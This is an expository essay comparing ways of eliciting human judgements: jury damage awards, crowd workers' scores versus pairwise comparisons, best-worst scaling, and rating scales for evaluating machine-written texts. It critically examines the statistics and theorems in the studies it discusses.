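Whether juries are less predictable than individuals depends on how one measures the spread of their awards. Schkade and colleagues conclude that juries are even less predictable. In a case about a child who swallowed a large amount of allergy medicine, the middle 80% of awards ran from $50,000 to $10 million for individuals and from $1 million to $50 million for juries. The juries' range is about five times as wide in dollars but narrower in proportion, because its top is 50 times its bottom, compared with 200 times for individuals. Across all 15 cases, differences between the cases explained 54% of the variance in the logarithms of jury awards, compared with 31% for individuals. Combining six opinions would probably produce some of this improvement without any discussion. The researchers attribute most of the wider spread in dollars to higher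 awards, not to erratic deliberation.

### The dispute over logarithms

A disagreement about real awards comes from the same choice of measure. In *The Predictability of Punitive Damages* (1997), Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues analysed actual verdicts. As Sunstein and colleagues summarise the work, the logarithms of the awards roughly followed a normal curve, and objective facts about a case, including the compensatory award, predicted them rather well. Eisenberg's team concluded that people had overstated how unpredictable punitive damages are.

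Sunstein and colleagues accept that the logarithms are fairly predictable and see no conflict with their own data. They object that the parties "live in a world of dollars, not of log dollars." A seemingly small error of 0.5 in base-10 logarithms is a factor of about three in dollars, so a company that expects to pay $1 million might pay about $320,000 or $3.2 million. The same error on a $10,000 award amounts to tens of thousands of dollars at most. Defendants who committed the same wrong can still pay very different sums, which is unfair, and the small chance of a ruinous award may make even large companies too cautious.

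In the later paper, the team added that Eisenberg and his colleagues had tested whether the facts of a case predict the award, while the experiments tested whether one jury's award predicts another's. The compensatory award is also unknown when somebody files a lawsuit, so a company can't use it to estimate its risk at that stage. The mock-jury study held compensation and company size constant, so neither could explain the variation in its awards.

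Both sides may be right, because the appropriate measure depends on what the number is for. Someone who only wants to know which of several cases is worst can use the logarithms or ranks of the dollar answers, and would learn a good deal from them. For a defendant, the dollar amount itself matters, because that is what the defendant has to pay.

Exxon funded both the individual study and the mock-jury study. Both papers acknowledge this and state that the company bears no responsibility for the analysis or conclusions. A large company has an interest in evidence that juries set damages erratically. The findings look most alarming in dollars, but the authors also published the figures for logarithms and ranks, which allow a milder conclusion.

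The experiments also left out much of what happens in court. The first study used brief written accounts without lawyers' arguments, and the second added only a short closing argument for each side. Real jurors usually hear how much money the plaintiff wants, and they may have just decided the compensation themselves. They can use either number as a reference point. This could make awards more predictable, but only by tying them to a figure that may have little to do with the proper punishment. Sunstein and colleagues cite experiments in which jurors awarded more when the plaintiff asked for more.

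### Taking the dollar question away from jurors

Sunstein and colleagues suggest that jurors should make the moral judgement and a fixed procedure should turn it into money. In one version, the jury scores the case on a bounded scale and the court converts the score to dollars with a formula. To test this on their own data, the researchers fitted a curve linking the average punishment score for each case to the median dollar award of everyone who had judged it, with separate curves for medium and large companies. They then compared how close artificial juries came to the median award of the whole sample when they answered in dollars and when they gave punishment scores for the formula to convert.

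The converted scores came closer to the target than the juries' dollar awards in 25 of the 28 cases, and in the median case their error was less than half as large. In one case with a median award of $1 million, the juries' dollar awards missed by $913,481 on average, and the converted scores missed by $402,414. Asking people how severely to punish therefore predicted the community's dollar figure better than asking a jury for dollars. The test somewhat overstates the formula's accuracy, because the researchers had fitted the formula to the same cases.

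The formula removes the scatter in awards, but their overall level is still arbitrary. If everyone invents a starting level, the median award is only the middle of a set of invented numbers, and a different population might produce a different median. Sunstein and colleagues recognise this problem. They say the public's median is a reasonable basis for the formula if the only complaint is that awards are unpredictable. If the complaint is that ordinary people can't know what a given sum would do to a company, they say experts should write the formula instead. They also consider handing the whole decision to judges, but point out that judges would also lack a reference point and would need guidelines.

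In the other version, the jury ranks the case among a fixed set of example cases, and the court derives the award from the case's rank. This gives the jurors something to compare with, which should reduce both the drift towards the middle and the scatter in dollar awards. It also relies on the order of cases, which people agreed about more than they agreed about the scores. But the researchers didn't test this procedure, and describe their proposals as partly thought experiments.

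In a study that Sunstein and colleagues discuss, Michael Saks and colleagues found that mock jurors' awards for pain and suffering varied much less when the jurors saw the average award for similar injuries, the range that covered most awards, or four example cases with their amounts. In Laming's experiment with tones, a reference sound lost much of its influence during a run of 100 judgements. A reference point may work better in court, because a juror makes only one judgement and has the examples at hand.

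However, the choice of examples could change the award. In an experiment that Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade describe, 114 people set punitive damages for a child's injury from a faulty safety cap, for a business fraud, or for both. The compensation was $500,000 for the injury and $10 million for the fraud. People who saw only one case gave a median of $2 million for the injury and $5 million for the fraud. Among those who saw both, 75% awarded more for the injury, and the median was $2.5 million for the injury and $0.5 million for the fraud. A fraud that ranks near the top of a list of frauds might rank near the bottom of a list that includes injured children, so the award would depend on which list the court chose.

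## Crowd workers scoring and comparing on seven tasks

The jury experiments could measure only how far people agreed, because nobody can check a juror's award against a correct amount. Shah and colleagues ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and five of them used questions with right answers, so they could count how often non-experts put two items in the wrong order when comparing them and when scoring them.

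The researchers randomly assigned the 100 workers in each experiment to one of two versions of the same task. In one version, workers gave a number for every item. In the other, they saw the items in pairs and picked the one in each pair that they thought had the higher number. The pay was 20 cents. Workers needed at least 100 approved jobs and an approval rate of 95%, and nobody could do the same experiment twice.

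In the five tasks with right answers, workers estimated how much of a box each of 25 circles filled, the ages of people in ten photographs, the distances between 16 pairs of American cities, the number of misspelled words in eight paragraphs, and the frequencies of ten piano notes. In the other two tasks, which asked for opinions, workers rated ten taglines for a product out of 10 and the relevance of 20 images to the search term "Internet" out of 100.

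To compare the two versions, the researchers turned the scores into comparisons. If a worker guessed that one person was 34 and the next was 41, the researchers counted this as choosing the second person as older. They counted equal guesses as half an error, the average from tossing a coin. For the two opinion tasks, "error" means the share of answers that disagreed with each other.

| Task | Comparing, 2014 | Scoring, 2014 | Comparing, revised | Scoring, revised |
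|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taglines | 29% | 31% | 44% | 42% |
| Image relevance | 22% | 27% | 31% | 35% |
| Ages | 13% | 17% | 13% | 17% |
| Misspelled words | 40% | 46% | 40% | 42% |
| Circles | 6% | 18% | 6% | 17% |
| Piano notes | 20% | 31% | 20% | 29% |
| City distances | 17% | 46% | 17% | 20% |

*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* reported the revised figures, and Shah and the same co-authors kept them in the 2016 journal version. Comparing produced fewer errors than scoring in all seven tasks in 2014, and in six after the revision. Most of the gaps also shrank. The largest, for city distances, fell from 29 percentage points to 3. The later versions don't explain the change.

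Miscalibration didn't cause any of these errors. The researchers compared each worker's scores only with that worker's other scores, so someone who guessed every age ten years too high would still have put the faces in the right order. The scorers' extra errors are therefore in addition to the noise from workers scoring too high or too low overall, which comparisons remove.

### Why sorting the scores is not the same as asking for comparisons

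If comparisons derived from people's scores were as accurate as comparisons people make directly, scores would allow estimates of quality at least as good as those from comparisons. An organiser could convert the scores into comparisons and apply any method that works on comparisons. The organiser could also use the sizes of the scores, which comparisons don't record.

The argument relies on the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory that no calculation on data can add information about what the data describe. Sorting is a calculation, so a sorted list of scores can't contain more information than the original scores.

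The theorem is correct, but it applies only if people's comparisons match the order of their scores. Suppose a worker sees photographs of a 40-year-old and a 43-year-old. Asked for their ages, the worker might say 44 and 42. Both guesses are close, but they put the two people in the wrong order. Asked who is older, the same worker might compare the faces, notice the greyer hair, and choose correctly. The worker didn't derive this answer from the two guesses, so the theorem doesn't limit how accurate that answer can be.

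Shah and colleagues conclude that people do not compare items by first scoring each one. They cite Stewart, Brown and Chater's work on tones, in which students nearly always heard which of two tones was higher but often gave the wrong number. The error rates are separate evidence, because if people compared by scoring and subtracting, the scoring and comparing versions of a task should have had the same error rate, apart from chance.

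The experiments support the claim that a direct comparison is less noisy than the difference between two scores. This is weaker than the claim that a comparison is less noisy than a single score, because the difference contains the errors in both scores. If each score has an independent error with standard deviation σ_s, the error in the difference has standard deviation √2 σ_s, or about 1.41 σ_s. The table compares this figure with σ_c, the noise in a direct comparison. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* nevertheless inferred in 2015 that σ_c is smaller than σ_s. In the journal version, Shah and co-authors claim only that σ_c is smaller than √2 σ_s.

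When workers compared ages directly, the error rate was 13%, which on a normal curve puts the true gap between two faces at 1.13 standard deviations of the noise. When their scores were subtracted instead, the error rate was 17%, which puts the gap at 0.95. If all the pairs were equally far apart in age, the noise in one comparison (σ_c) would be about 1.2 times the noise in one score (σ_s). Comparing two faces would then be noisier than scoring one, but less noisy than scoring both and subtracting. The same rough calculation on the revised figures gives ratios between 0.87 and 1.25 for the five tasks with right answers, so one comparison was about as noisy as one score.

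### Could the difference be chance?

Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, tested whether the two kinds of answers differ. They used data from six of the experiments, leaving out the one with circles, whose sizes varied from worker to worker. This gave them 2,017 direct comparisons and 1,671 comparisons derived from scores.

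For each pair of items, their test compares how often the first item beat the second in the two sets of answers. It then pools the answers, randomly splits them into two sets again, and recalculates the difference, repeating this many times. If the real difference is larger than nearly all of the reshuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. For the six experiments together, the p-value was 0.003, meaning only about three reshuffles in a thousand gave a difference as large as the real one.

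| Task | p-value |
|---|---|
| Ages | 0.001 |
| Taglines | 0.083 |
| Image relevance | 0.187 |
| Piano notes | 0.514 |
| Misspelled words | 0.657 |
| City distances | 0.75 |

Guessing ages was the only task that gave a clear result on its own. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that scores and comparisons differ more in subjective tasks, and they count guessing ages as one. The p-values are weak evidence for this, because they depend on the amount of data as well as the size of the difference. The pairs of faces didn't form a connected chain, so there were probably only a few different pairs with many answers each, which would make a difference easier to detect.

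The test shows that the answers differ, but not which kind is more accurate. It also treats all the answers as independent, although each worker gave several, so a few careless workers could make the difference look more certain than it is.

Given the test result for city distances, the revised error rate is probably correct. The test had about 400 answers of each kind. With that much data, a gap between 17% and 46% would have been very hard to miss, but a gap between 17% and 20% could easily look like chance.

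### Equal scores and tasks without right answers

Counting an equal score as half an error is fair if the worker really can't see a difference, since a worker forced to choose would then be wrong half the time. It is less fair if the worker has rounded two different impressions to the same number. How much this matters depends on how many scores were equal, which we can work out from the standard deviations that Shah and co-authors published. Each answer counted as 0, ½ or 1, so if m is the average error and t is the share of pairs with equal scores,

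variance = m − m² − t/4

For the circles, m is 0.17 and the standard deviation is 0.31, so t is about 0.18. Workers apparently gave both circles the same score in 18% of the pairs, which accounts for 9 of the 17 percentage points of error. They put only about 8% of the pairs in the wrong order, while workers who made comparisons did so for 6%. The same calculation gives equal scores for about 13% of the pairs of paragraphs, 8% of the piano notes, 6% of the city distances and almost none of the faces. These estimates are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

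Most of the advantage of comparing circles therefore came from making people choose when they would otherwise have given the same number. Forcing a choice helps an organiser who has only one judgement of each pair. It would help less with several judges, because their average scores would rarely be exactly equal. A finer scale probably wouldn't help much, since workers could already answer with any percentage.

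For taglines and search results, the researchers could measure only disagreement. People who share a prejudice will agree with each other, so low disagreement doesn't show that they are right. Two people choosing at random would disagree half the time, so the revised figures of 42% and 44% for taglines mean that workers agreed on the order only slightly more often than chance in either version. One reason may be that the task asked them to consider originality, clarity and relevance together, without saying how much each should count.

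Judging a footbridge design is more like judging a tagline than judging a circle. In the original figures, comparing taglines had an advantage of two percentage points over scoring them. In the revised figures, scoring had an equally small advantage. These experiments therefore give little reason to expect that comparisons alone would make residents agree about bridges.

### Were comparisons faster?

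In every task, workers who made comparisons finished sooner than those who gave scores. Shah and colleagues present this as a second advantage, because an organiser could collect more judgements for the same money. But the times are for the whole task, and the two versions required different numbers of answers.

For the age task, Rastogi and colleagues report 225 direct comparisons and 275 comparisons derived from scores, a total of 500 from 100 workers, or five each. Workers who compared saw the ten faces in five pairs and gave five answers, while those who scored gave ten. The ratio of answers was the same in the other five tasks. The table uses the revised times, which are medians.

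| Task | Comparisons per worker | Scores per worker | Time to compare | Time to score | Seconds per comparison | Seconds per score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taglines | 5 | 10 | 251 s | 342 s | 50 | 34 |
| Image relevance | 10 | 20 | 105 s | 185 s | 11 | 9 |
| Ages | 5 | 10 | 31 s | 70 s | 6 | 7 |
| Misspelled words | 4 | 8 | 316 s | 525 s | 79 | 66 |
| Piano notes | 5 | 10 | 66 s | 134 s | 13 | 13 |
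| City distances | 8 | 16 | 84 s | 144 s | 11 | 9 |

For the circles, workers took 98 seconds to compare and 181 seconds to score all 25.

A comparison took about as long as a score, and considerably longer for taglines, as one would expect when the worker has to look at two items before answering. The original version gave different times for two of the tasks, with 144 seconds for comparing the paragraphs and 305 seconds for scoring the distances. With those figures, a comparison would be nearly twice as fast as a score in both tasks, so part of the claim about speed depends on which version is right.

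Comparing was still the quicker way to go through a fixed set of items once, but it orders fewer pairs. With ten items, five comparisons order only five pairs, while ten scores order all 45 except ties, though with more mistakes per pair. Having each worker compare every face with four others would take 20 comparisons, or about two minutes at six seconds each, whereas scoring the ten faces took 70 seconds.

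### Combining the answers of five workers

Organisers usually combine several people's answers, so they need to know more than the error in a single answer. Shah and colleagues drew five workers at random from each version of a task and combined their answers into one estimate per item, averaging the scores and using Thurstone's model for the comparisons. They then checked the estimates against the truth. They repeated this procedure 100 times.

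They could do this for only three tasks. Taglines and search results had no right answers, and no two workers had seen the same circles. The pairs of faces did not form the connected chain that the model needs.

| Task | Squared error, comparing | Squared error, scoring | Pairs in the wrong order, comparing | Pairs in the wrong order, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled words | 0.358 | 0.350 | 36% | 44% |
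| City distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 23% | 46% |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 24% | 35% |

The squared errors are averages per item, after rescaling both the true values and the estimates to run from −1 to +1. The percentages come from Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

Comparisons gave a better order in all three tasks, even though five workers supplied only half as many comparisons as scores. The results for squared error are less clear. Scores came slightly closer to the true numbers of misspelled words, but the difference of 0.008 is much smaller than the standard deviations between runs, which were 0.12 for comparing and 0.21 for scoring. For piano notes, both methods gave poor estimates. If the ten notes had been evenly spaced, guessing the midpoint for every note would have given a squared error of about 0.41, lower than either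 result.

The 46% figure for city distances is odd, because the revised error rates show a single worker's scores putting only 20% of pairs in the wrong order, and averaging five workers should normally improve on that. A few wildly wrong distances may have dominated the averages, as a few enormous awards did with the jurors, in which case the median would have worked better. Or the researchers may have corrected the error rates but not these results, which are the same in both versions and match the original error rate of 46%. The large advantage of comparisons for city distances is uncertain until somebody explains the discrepancy.

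### When comparisons give the better final estimate

Shah and colleagues also proved a theorem about when comparisons give a smaller error than scores. Suppose an organiser has d items and can pay for n answers. Scores are divided equally among the items, so each item gets n/d, while comparisons are divided equally among all pairs. The theorem assumes that the true qualities lie between −B and B, that errors follow a normal curve, and that all workers are equally noisy. Error here means the smallest error that any method can guarantee, whatever the true qualities are.

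For scores, the average squared error per item is

d σ_s² / n

This is the usual formula for an average. With 10 items and 1,000 scores, each item gets 100 scores, and the squared error is a hundredth of the squared noise. For comparisons, the theorem gives only a range:

0.0008 κ × d σ_c² / n ≤ squared error ≤ (5/κ²) × d σ_c² / n

κ is the probability that an item of the highest possible quality beats one of the lowest, multiplied by the probability that it loses. When the best item almost always wins, κ is close to zero and the upper limit becomes very large. This is the same difficulty that arose when Ann and Ben both chose X.

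Both formulas contain d/n, so doubling the number of answers halves the error of scores and both limits for comparisons. Once there are enough answers for the theorem to apply, whether comparisons are better depends on the two noise levels and on how far apart the items are, not on the number of answers or items. The single bit in a comparison therefore doesn't become a worse handicap as the number of items grows.

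The theorem's two constants are too far apart to show whether scores or comparisons are better at realistic noise levels. Suppose B and σ_c are both 1. The best possible item then beats the worst 97.7% of the time, so κ is 0.977 × 0.023, or about 0.022. The upper constant, 5/κ², is about 10,000, and the lower constant is about 0.000018. The theorem therefore guarantees an advantage for comparisons only if σ_s is above 100, and for scores only if σ_s is below about 0.004. Since the true qualities run only from −1 to 1, a score with a typical error of 100 would be worthless.

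The theorem is not much more helpful when items are close together. Even at the largest possible value of κ, one quarter, the upper constant is 80, so the theorem guarantees an advantage for comparisons only when a score is about nine times as noisy as a comparison. In the five tasks with right answers, the two noise levels seem to have been roughly equal.

The true boundary is probably much less extreme. Shah and co-authors ran simulations with B and σ_c equal to 1 and found constants between 0 and 9 when every pair could be compared, while the theorem's upper limit is about 10,000. If the constant were 9, comparisons would be better whenever a score was more than three times as noisy as a comparison. The journal version no longer gives numerical constants and leaves the exact boundary for future work. Lee and Courtade have since improved the lower limits in *Minimax Bounds for Generalized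 Pairwise Comparisons*.

Because the theorem assumes that scores are right on average, it also leaves out the miscalibration that put Y ahead of X when Ann and Ben each scored one item. Accounting for that miscalibration would favour comparisons.

### Choosing which pairs to compare

The theorem assumes that people compare every pair, which is rarely practical with many items. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* shows that an organiser can use far fewer pairs, but that the choice of pairs matters.

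Comparing items in a chain is a poor choice because errors accumulate. If workers compare the first of a hundred essays with the second, the second with the third, and so on, the estimated distance between the first and the last depends on 99 separate steps. Splitting the essays into two groups connected by only one pair is also poor, because every comparison between the groups depends on that pair. With a fixed number of answers, doubling the number of items multiplies the total squared error by about four when workers compare every pair, but by at least eight in the worst case for these two designs.

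Comparing every item with one central item performs about as well as comparing every pair, apart from a constant factor. The central item acts as a reference point that nobody has to score. It should probably be of middling quality, since an item that always wins or always loses reveals little about the others. Another efficient design compares each item with a few others, chosen so that the pairs connect the whole set well. Comparing each of the hundred essays with six others would require 300 different pairs instead of 4,950.

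The researchers tested five designs on Mechanical Turk, with 140 workers for each of three tasks: circles, ages and city distances. Comparing every pair gave the lowest error and the chain gave the highest, as the theory predicts. They did not test the central item with real workers, although it did well in their simulations.

Workers could also pick the best of several items instead of the better of two. According to the same paper, this changes the constants but not how the error depends on the number of items and answers. The paper covers only small groups, because people find it hard to compare many items at once.

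### Trying both formats first

Because the noise levels matter and the theorem doesn't show how much, Shah and colleagues advise organisers to run a small pilot. They suggest collecting a few scores and a few comparisons for items whose true values are known, estimating the noise in each format, and using comparisons if their noise is low enough. Their bounds are too loose to set that threshold, but an organiser can avoid needing one by combining the pilot answers separately for each format and checking which result is closer to the known values.

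"A few" answers may not be enough. An organiser would need about 360 answers in each format, by the usual formula, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 20% and 29%, as in the piano task. For 13% and 17%, as with the ages, the number is about 1,250. A smaller pilot could still reveal a large difference, and if the difference is small, choosing the wrong format does little harm.

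The pilot should give each format the same amount of paid time, not the same number of answers or workers, because a comparison can take longer than a score. The organiser also has to decide whether the results need to give an order, for example to choose a winner, or a number, such as how many corrections a text needs. In the task with misspelled words, comparisons gave a better order but scores came marginally closer to the true counts.

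The advice is hardest to follow for opinions, because a tagline or a bridge has no true value to check against. An organiser could use items that experts have already judged, but the pilot would then measure how closely non-experts match those experts. Using items from a different task that has known answers is risky, because the advantage of comparing over scoring varied so much between circles and taglines.

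An organiser can also ask for both rankings and numbers. In *Enhancing Collective Estimates by Aggregating Cardinal and Ordinal Inputs*, Kemmer, Yoo and colleagues asked crowd workers to rank images by how many dots they contained and to estimate the numbers. They were studying whether combining the two kinds of answers improves the group's estimates.

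## Rating words, machine-written texts and translations

When crowd workers judged taglines, comparing had little or no advantage over scoring. Researchers who build language software often need people to make similar judgments, such as how positive a word is, how clear a machine-written text is, or how good a translation is. There is rarely a right answer to check these judgments against. Several researchers have tested whether the way they ask for them makes a difference.

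### Picking the best and worst of four

Best-worst scaling, which Jordan Louviere introduced in 1991, collects comparisons without asking about every pair. Judges see a few items at a time, usually four, and pick the best and the worst. Suppose a judge sees "delighted", "pleased", "bored" and "furious", and picks "delighted" as the most positive and "furious" as the most negative. The judge has then ranked "delighted" above the other three words, and both "pleased" and "bored" above "furious". That settles five of the six possible pairs, leaving only the order of "pleased" and "bored" unknown.

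Each item appears in several different sets of four. A simple count then gives its score, as in *You are an expert annotator* (2024):

score = (times chosen best − times chosen worst) / times shown

If judges see an item 8 times and pick it as the best 5 times and as the worst once, it scores (5 − 1) / 8 = 0.5. Scores range from −1 to 1. Researchers usually find that 1.5 to 2 sets per item are enough. A hundred essays would need 150 to 200 sets, with each essay appearing in six to eight of them, instead of 4,950 pairwise comparisons.

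Ordinary measures of agreement don't suit this method. Mohammad and Kiritchenko explain that when judges disagree about which of two words is the most positive in a set, the two words get similar scores, as they should. Thurstone's law uses disagreement in the same way.

In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) compared best-worst scaling with numeric ratings on 3,207 English words and short phrases. Crowd workers judged how positive or negative each term was. For the ratings, 20 workers gave each term a number from −4 to +4, with example words for the middle and both ends of the scale. For best-worst scaling, each term appeared in eight sets of four, and ten workers judged each set. Each method used about 64,000 judgements, counting one worker's response to a set of four as one judgement.

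Nobody knows the true positivity of a word, so the researchers measured whether each method would give the same result twice. They randomly split the judgements into two halves, scored every term from each half, and checked how closely the two rankings matched. The table gives the average correlation over 100 such splits.

| Terms | Number of terms | Best-worst scaling | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
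| All terms | 3,207 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Single words | 1,621 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Phrases with an adverb such as "fairly" | 724 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Phrases with a verb such as "might" | 418 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Phrases with a negator such as "never" | 444 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Positive phrases with a negator | 83 | 0.79 | 0.17 |

For single words, best-worst scaling and ratings were both highly repeatable, with only a small gap between them. But when reliability is already close to 1, even a small improvement takes many more judgements. For the full list, best-worst scaling reached a split-half reliability of 0.95 with about three judgements per term in each half, while ratings needed ten.

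The gap was very large for positive phrases with a negator, such as "nothing wrong" and "not hurt". Some of the drop for ratings is to be expected, because these phrases are probably all mildly positive, and similar items are harder to put in a repeatable order than words as different as "delighted" and "furious". But this similarity can't explain all of the drop, since best-worst scaling still reached 0.79 on the same phrases.

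The two methods also put these 83 phrases in unrelated orders, with a correlation of −0.05. Noise alone doesn't explain this, because given how repeatable each method was, the correlation should have been about 0.5 if both had measured the same quality. Workers may have understood the phrases differently when they saw them alone than when they saw them beside other terms. The methods' repeatability doesn't show which understanding was right.

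Individual workers also changed their ratings when Kiritchenko and Mohammad asked them to rate 180 terms again, between a few minutes and a few days later. The rating changed in 37% of cases, by an average of 1.27 points when it did, and changes were more common after longer gaps. The paper doesn't report how often workers changed their best-worst choices.

A best-worst score depends on the other items in the set. On the rating scale, 0 meant neither positive nor negative, but in best-worst scaling it means only that judges picked a term as best as often as they picked it as worst. If most of the terms were positive, a neutral word would score below 0. Someone who needs to know whether a word is positive, and not just more positive than the others, would need a rating or some reference words.

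### Ratings may be cheaper for the same result

A best-worst question takes more work than a single rating, because the worker has to read four items to answer it. Kiritchenko and Mohammad left this difference out of their study. *Baby Bear* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which best-worst questions took about 4.5 times as long as assigning an item to a category. If that ratio held for the sentiment task, the three best-worst judgements needed to reach a reliability of 0.95 would take as long as 13.5 ratings, about a third longer than the ten ratings needed to reach the same reliability. This is only a rough guide, because the ratio comes from a different task, but the extra time per question could cancel the whole saving from needing fewer judgements.

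Han and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to rate large collections. They asked crowd workers to rate how positive or negative 100 Amazon product reviews were, using three formats: a scale with seven labelled points, a slider, and a blank line to click on. Ten workers rated each review in each format. Other versions had separate scales for positive and negative feelings.

| Format | Consistency of single ratings | Correlation of average rating with the reviewer's stars |
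|---|---|---|
| Seven labelled points | 0.74 | 0.881 |
| Slider | 0.74 | 0.881 |
| Blank line | 0.64 | 0.877 |
| Seven points, separate scales | 0.60 | 0.828 |
| Slider, separate scales | 0.65 | 0.872 |
| Blank line, separate scales | 0.65 | 0.879 |

Consistency here is an intraclass correlation, which would be 1 if all workers gave each review the same number. The slider and the seven points did equally well on both measures, which fits the earlier evidence that people can't use many scale points. The separate scales made ratings less consistent, both with seven points and with the slider, perhaps because workers had to decide which scale applied before using it.

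The researchers also compared the formats with an order from repeated best-worst scaling, using a procedure similar to one computers use to sort lists. Workers pick the best and worst of four reviews, then see those two again with two new ones. Reviews that beat the best go in an upper pile, those below the worst go in a lower pile, and the rest go in the middle. Repeating this within each pile gives 27 ordered groups after three rounds. With only one worker per review, slider ratings came closer to this order than the other formats, and the single slider was also the quickest. Han and colleagues conclude that researchers can "comfortably rely" on direct ratings as a more efficient and similarly robust method.

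The conclusion goes somewhat beyond the experiment. The researchers treated the best-worst order as the target, so they couldn't have found that sliders were more accurate, and they didn't compare the two methods at equal cost. Reviews are also an easy case, because most reviewers make their opinion clear. When workers used the same slider to rate replies in a conversation, their ratings correlated at only about 0.3. The results for reviews agree with those for single words, where averages of ten ratings were so repeatable that best-worst scaling could add little.

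### Ratings and preferences for machine-written texts

In *Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation* (2010), Belz and Kow tested both formats on texts that computer programs had written or edited. In each of three tasks, one group of people rated texts one at a time. Another group saw two texts side by side and moved a slider towards the one they preferred, moving it further if their preference was stronger.

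The texts were wind forecasts of a kind used on offshore oil rigs, short descriptions of pictures of furniture and faces, and Wikipedia introductions in which programs had chosen how to refer to people. Most of the judges were linguistics students, but university staff with no experience of language technology rated the forecasts.

| Texts | Quality | Agreement, ratings | Agreement, preferences | Pairs told apart, ratings | Pairs told apart, preferences |
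|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Clarity | 0.54 | 0.72 | 19 of 45 | 26 of 45 |
| Wikipedia | Fluency | 0.76 | 0.73 | 27 of 45 | 24 of 45 |
| Forecasts | Clarity | 0.50 | 0.63 | 24 of 55 | 34 of 55 |
| Forecasts | Readability | 0.53 | 0.54 | 23 of 55 | 32 of 55 |
| Pictures | Clarity | 0.47 | 0.57 | 7 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
| Pictures | Fluency | 0.68 | 0.65 | 15 of 28 | 22 of 28 |

Agreement in this table is Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similarly the judges ranked the sources of the texts. The sources were mostly programs, but each task also included some human writing. The last two columns show how many pairs of sources had a statistically significant difference.

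Preferences look better than ratings on most measures, but in two of the comparisons they also had more data. Each source appeared in 44 ratings and 220 preference judgements for the forecasts, and in 112 and 784 for the pictures. More data makes it easier to tell two sources apart, whatever the format. Each judge of the forecasts also saw every source about ten times when giving preferences but only twice when giving ratings, which should make the judges' rankings more stable and raise agreement between them.

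The Wikipedia task is the fairest test, because both groups gave 300 judgements of each quality. Preferences worked clearly better than ratings for clarity and slightly worse for fluency. Judges' consistency with themselves rose from 0.53 with ratings to 0.69 with preferences for clarity, but barely changed for fluency. Belz and Kow think fluency may have been an exception partly because judges compared each program's text only with the original Wikipedia text.

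The Wikipedia ratings suggested that the programs differed less in clarity than in fluency. When judges gave preferences instead, the programs differed about equally in both. Belz and Kow conclude that judges had found clarity harder to rate, so noise in the ratings made the programs look more similar in clarity than they were.

For the pictures, people rated texts on an unnumbered slider that ran from "worst" to "best". They used it so differently that the ratings for clarity depended more on who was judging than on which program had written the text. Yet the judges ranked the programs fairly similarly, much as the mock jurors agreed on the order of cases but chose very different sums. Han and colleagues' slider may have worked better because its ends, "negative" and "positive", are clearer than "worst" and "best".

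Belz and Kow say that people make relative judgements far more quickly than ratings, but give no times. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, a single comparison took about as long as a single score. The number of pairings also rises with the number of programs, and comparing all eleven sources of forecasts required 55.

### How an average can reverse a preference

Researchers usually rank programs by averaging the ratings of their texts. As Stevens warned, averaging assumes that the points on the scale are equally spaced. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, mention a survey of 38 papers that used such scales. Thirty-one of them treated the points as equally spaced, and only one justified doing so.

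Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also prove that averaging can put two programs in the wrong order because of rounding, even if one careful judge rates everything and the steps between scores are exactly equal.

Suppose a judge knows the exact quality of each text, from 0 to 1, but has to answer on a three-point scale. The judge gives a 1 to texts with a quality up to 0.33, a 2 to those up to 0.67, and a 3 to anything better. Two programs, A and B, each write two texts.

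| Program | What the texts are worth | Ratings | Average worth | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.34 and 0.34 | 2 and 2 | 0.34 | 2 |
| B | 0.32 and 0.66 | 1 and 2 | 0.49 | 1.5 |

Program B's texts are better on average, but Program A gets the higher average rating because both of its texts are just good enough for a 2, while each of B's falls just short of the next rating up.

The proof uses the same idea. If the judge always rounds up to the next whole point, each rating is the text's true worth in points plus the amount added by rounding. One point here is a third of the scale, so A's texts are worth 1.02 points on average and B's are worth 1.47. Rounding adds 0.98 to A's average and only 0.03 to B's. The order reverses because rounding adds 0.95 more to A's average than to B's, which is larger than B's real advantage of 0.45.

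A reversal can happen only if the true averages are less than one point apart and one program's texts gain much more from rounding than the other's. With many varied texts, the gains would tend to even out. They would also matter less if judges drew the line between 1 and 2 in different places, since some would then give A's texts a 1. The example is therefore extreme, but Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that researchers often compare a new program with one that is nearly as good, and small errors matter more in that case.

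Comparisons wouldn't have given the right answer either. Each of A's texts beats B's weaker text and loses to B's stronger one, so the programs would tie. Comparisons record that 0.66 beats 0.34 and that 0.34 beats 0.32, but not that the first gap is 16 times the second.

This is close to Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's objection to comparisons. A program might win more than half of its comparisons and still be the worse choice because it occasionally fails disastrously. Suppose a program writes the better story six times out of ten but produces gibberish the other four times. Many people would prefer a program that is always slightly duller. Scores can reflect how bad the failures are if the scale's range is wide enough.

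A finer scale reduces the rounding problem, so Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend scores from 0 to 100 instead of five-point scales. But it doesn't solve miscalibration. According to a theorem they cite, averaging across judges works if everyone agrees on the best and worst possible outcomes and gives them the same numbers. An organiser could provide a perfect and a useless translation of a sentence as reference points, but nobody can provide a perfect story, because stories can be good in so many different ways.

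### Asking which writer is better

For stories, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose showing each judge several texts from each program, then asking for the probability, from 0 to 100%, that one program is the better writer. The judge decides how much an occasional very bad story matters. This method combines a comparison with a numeric score on which 50% means no preference.

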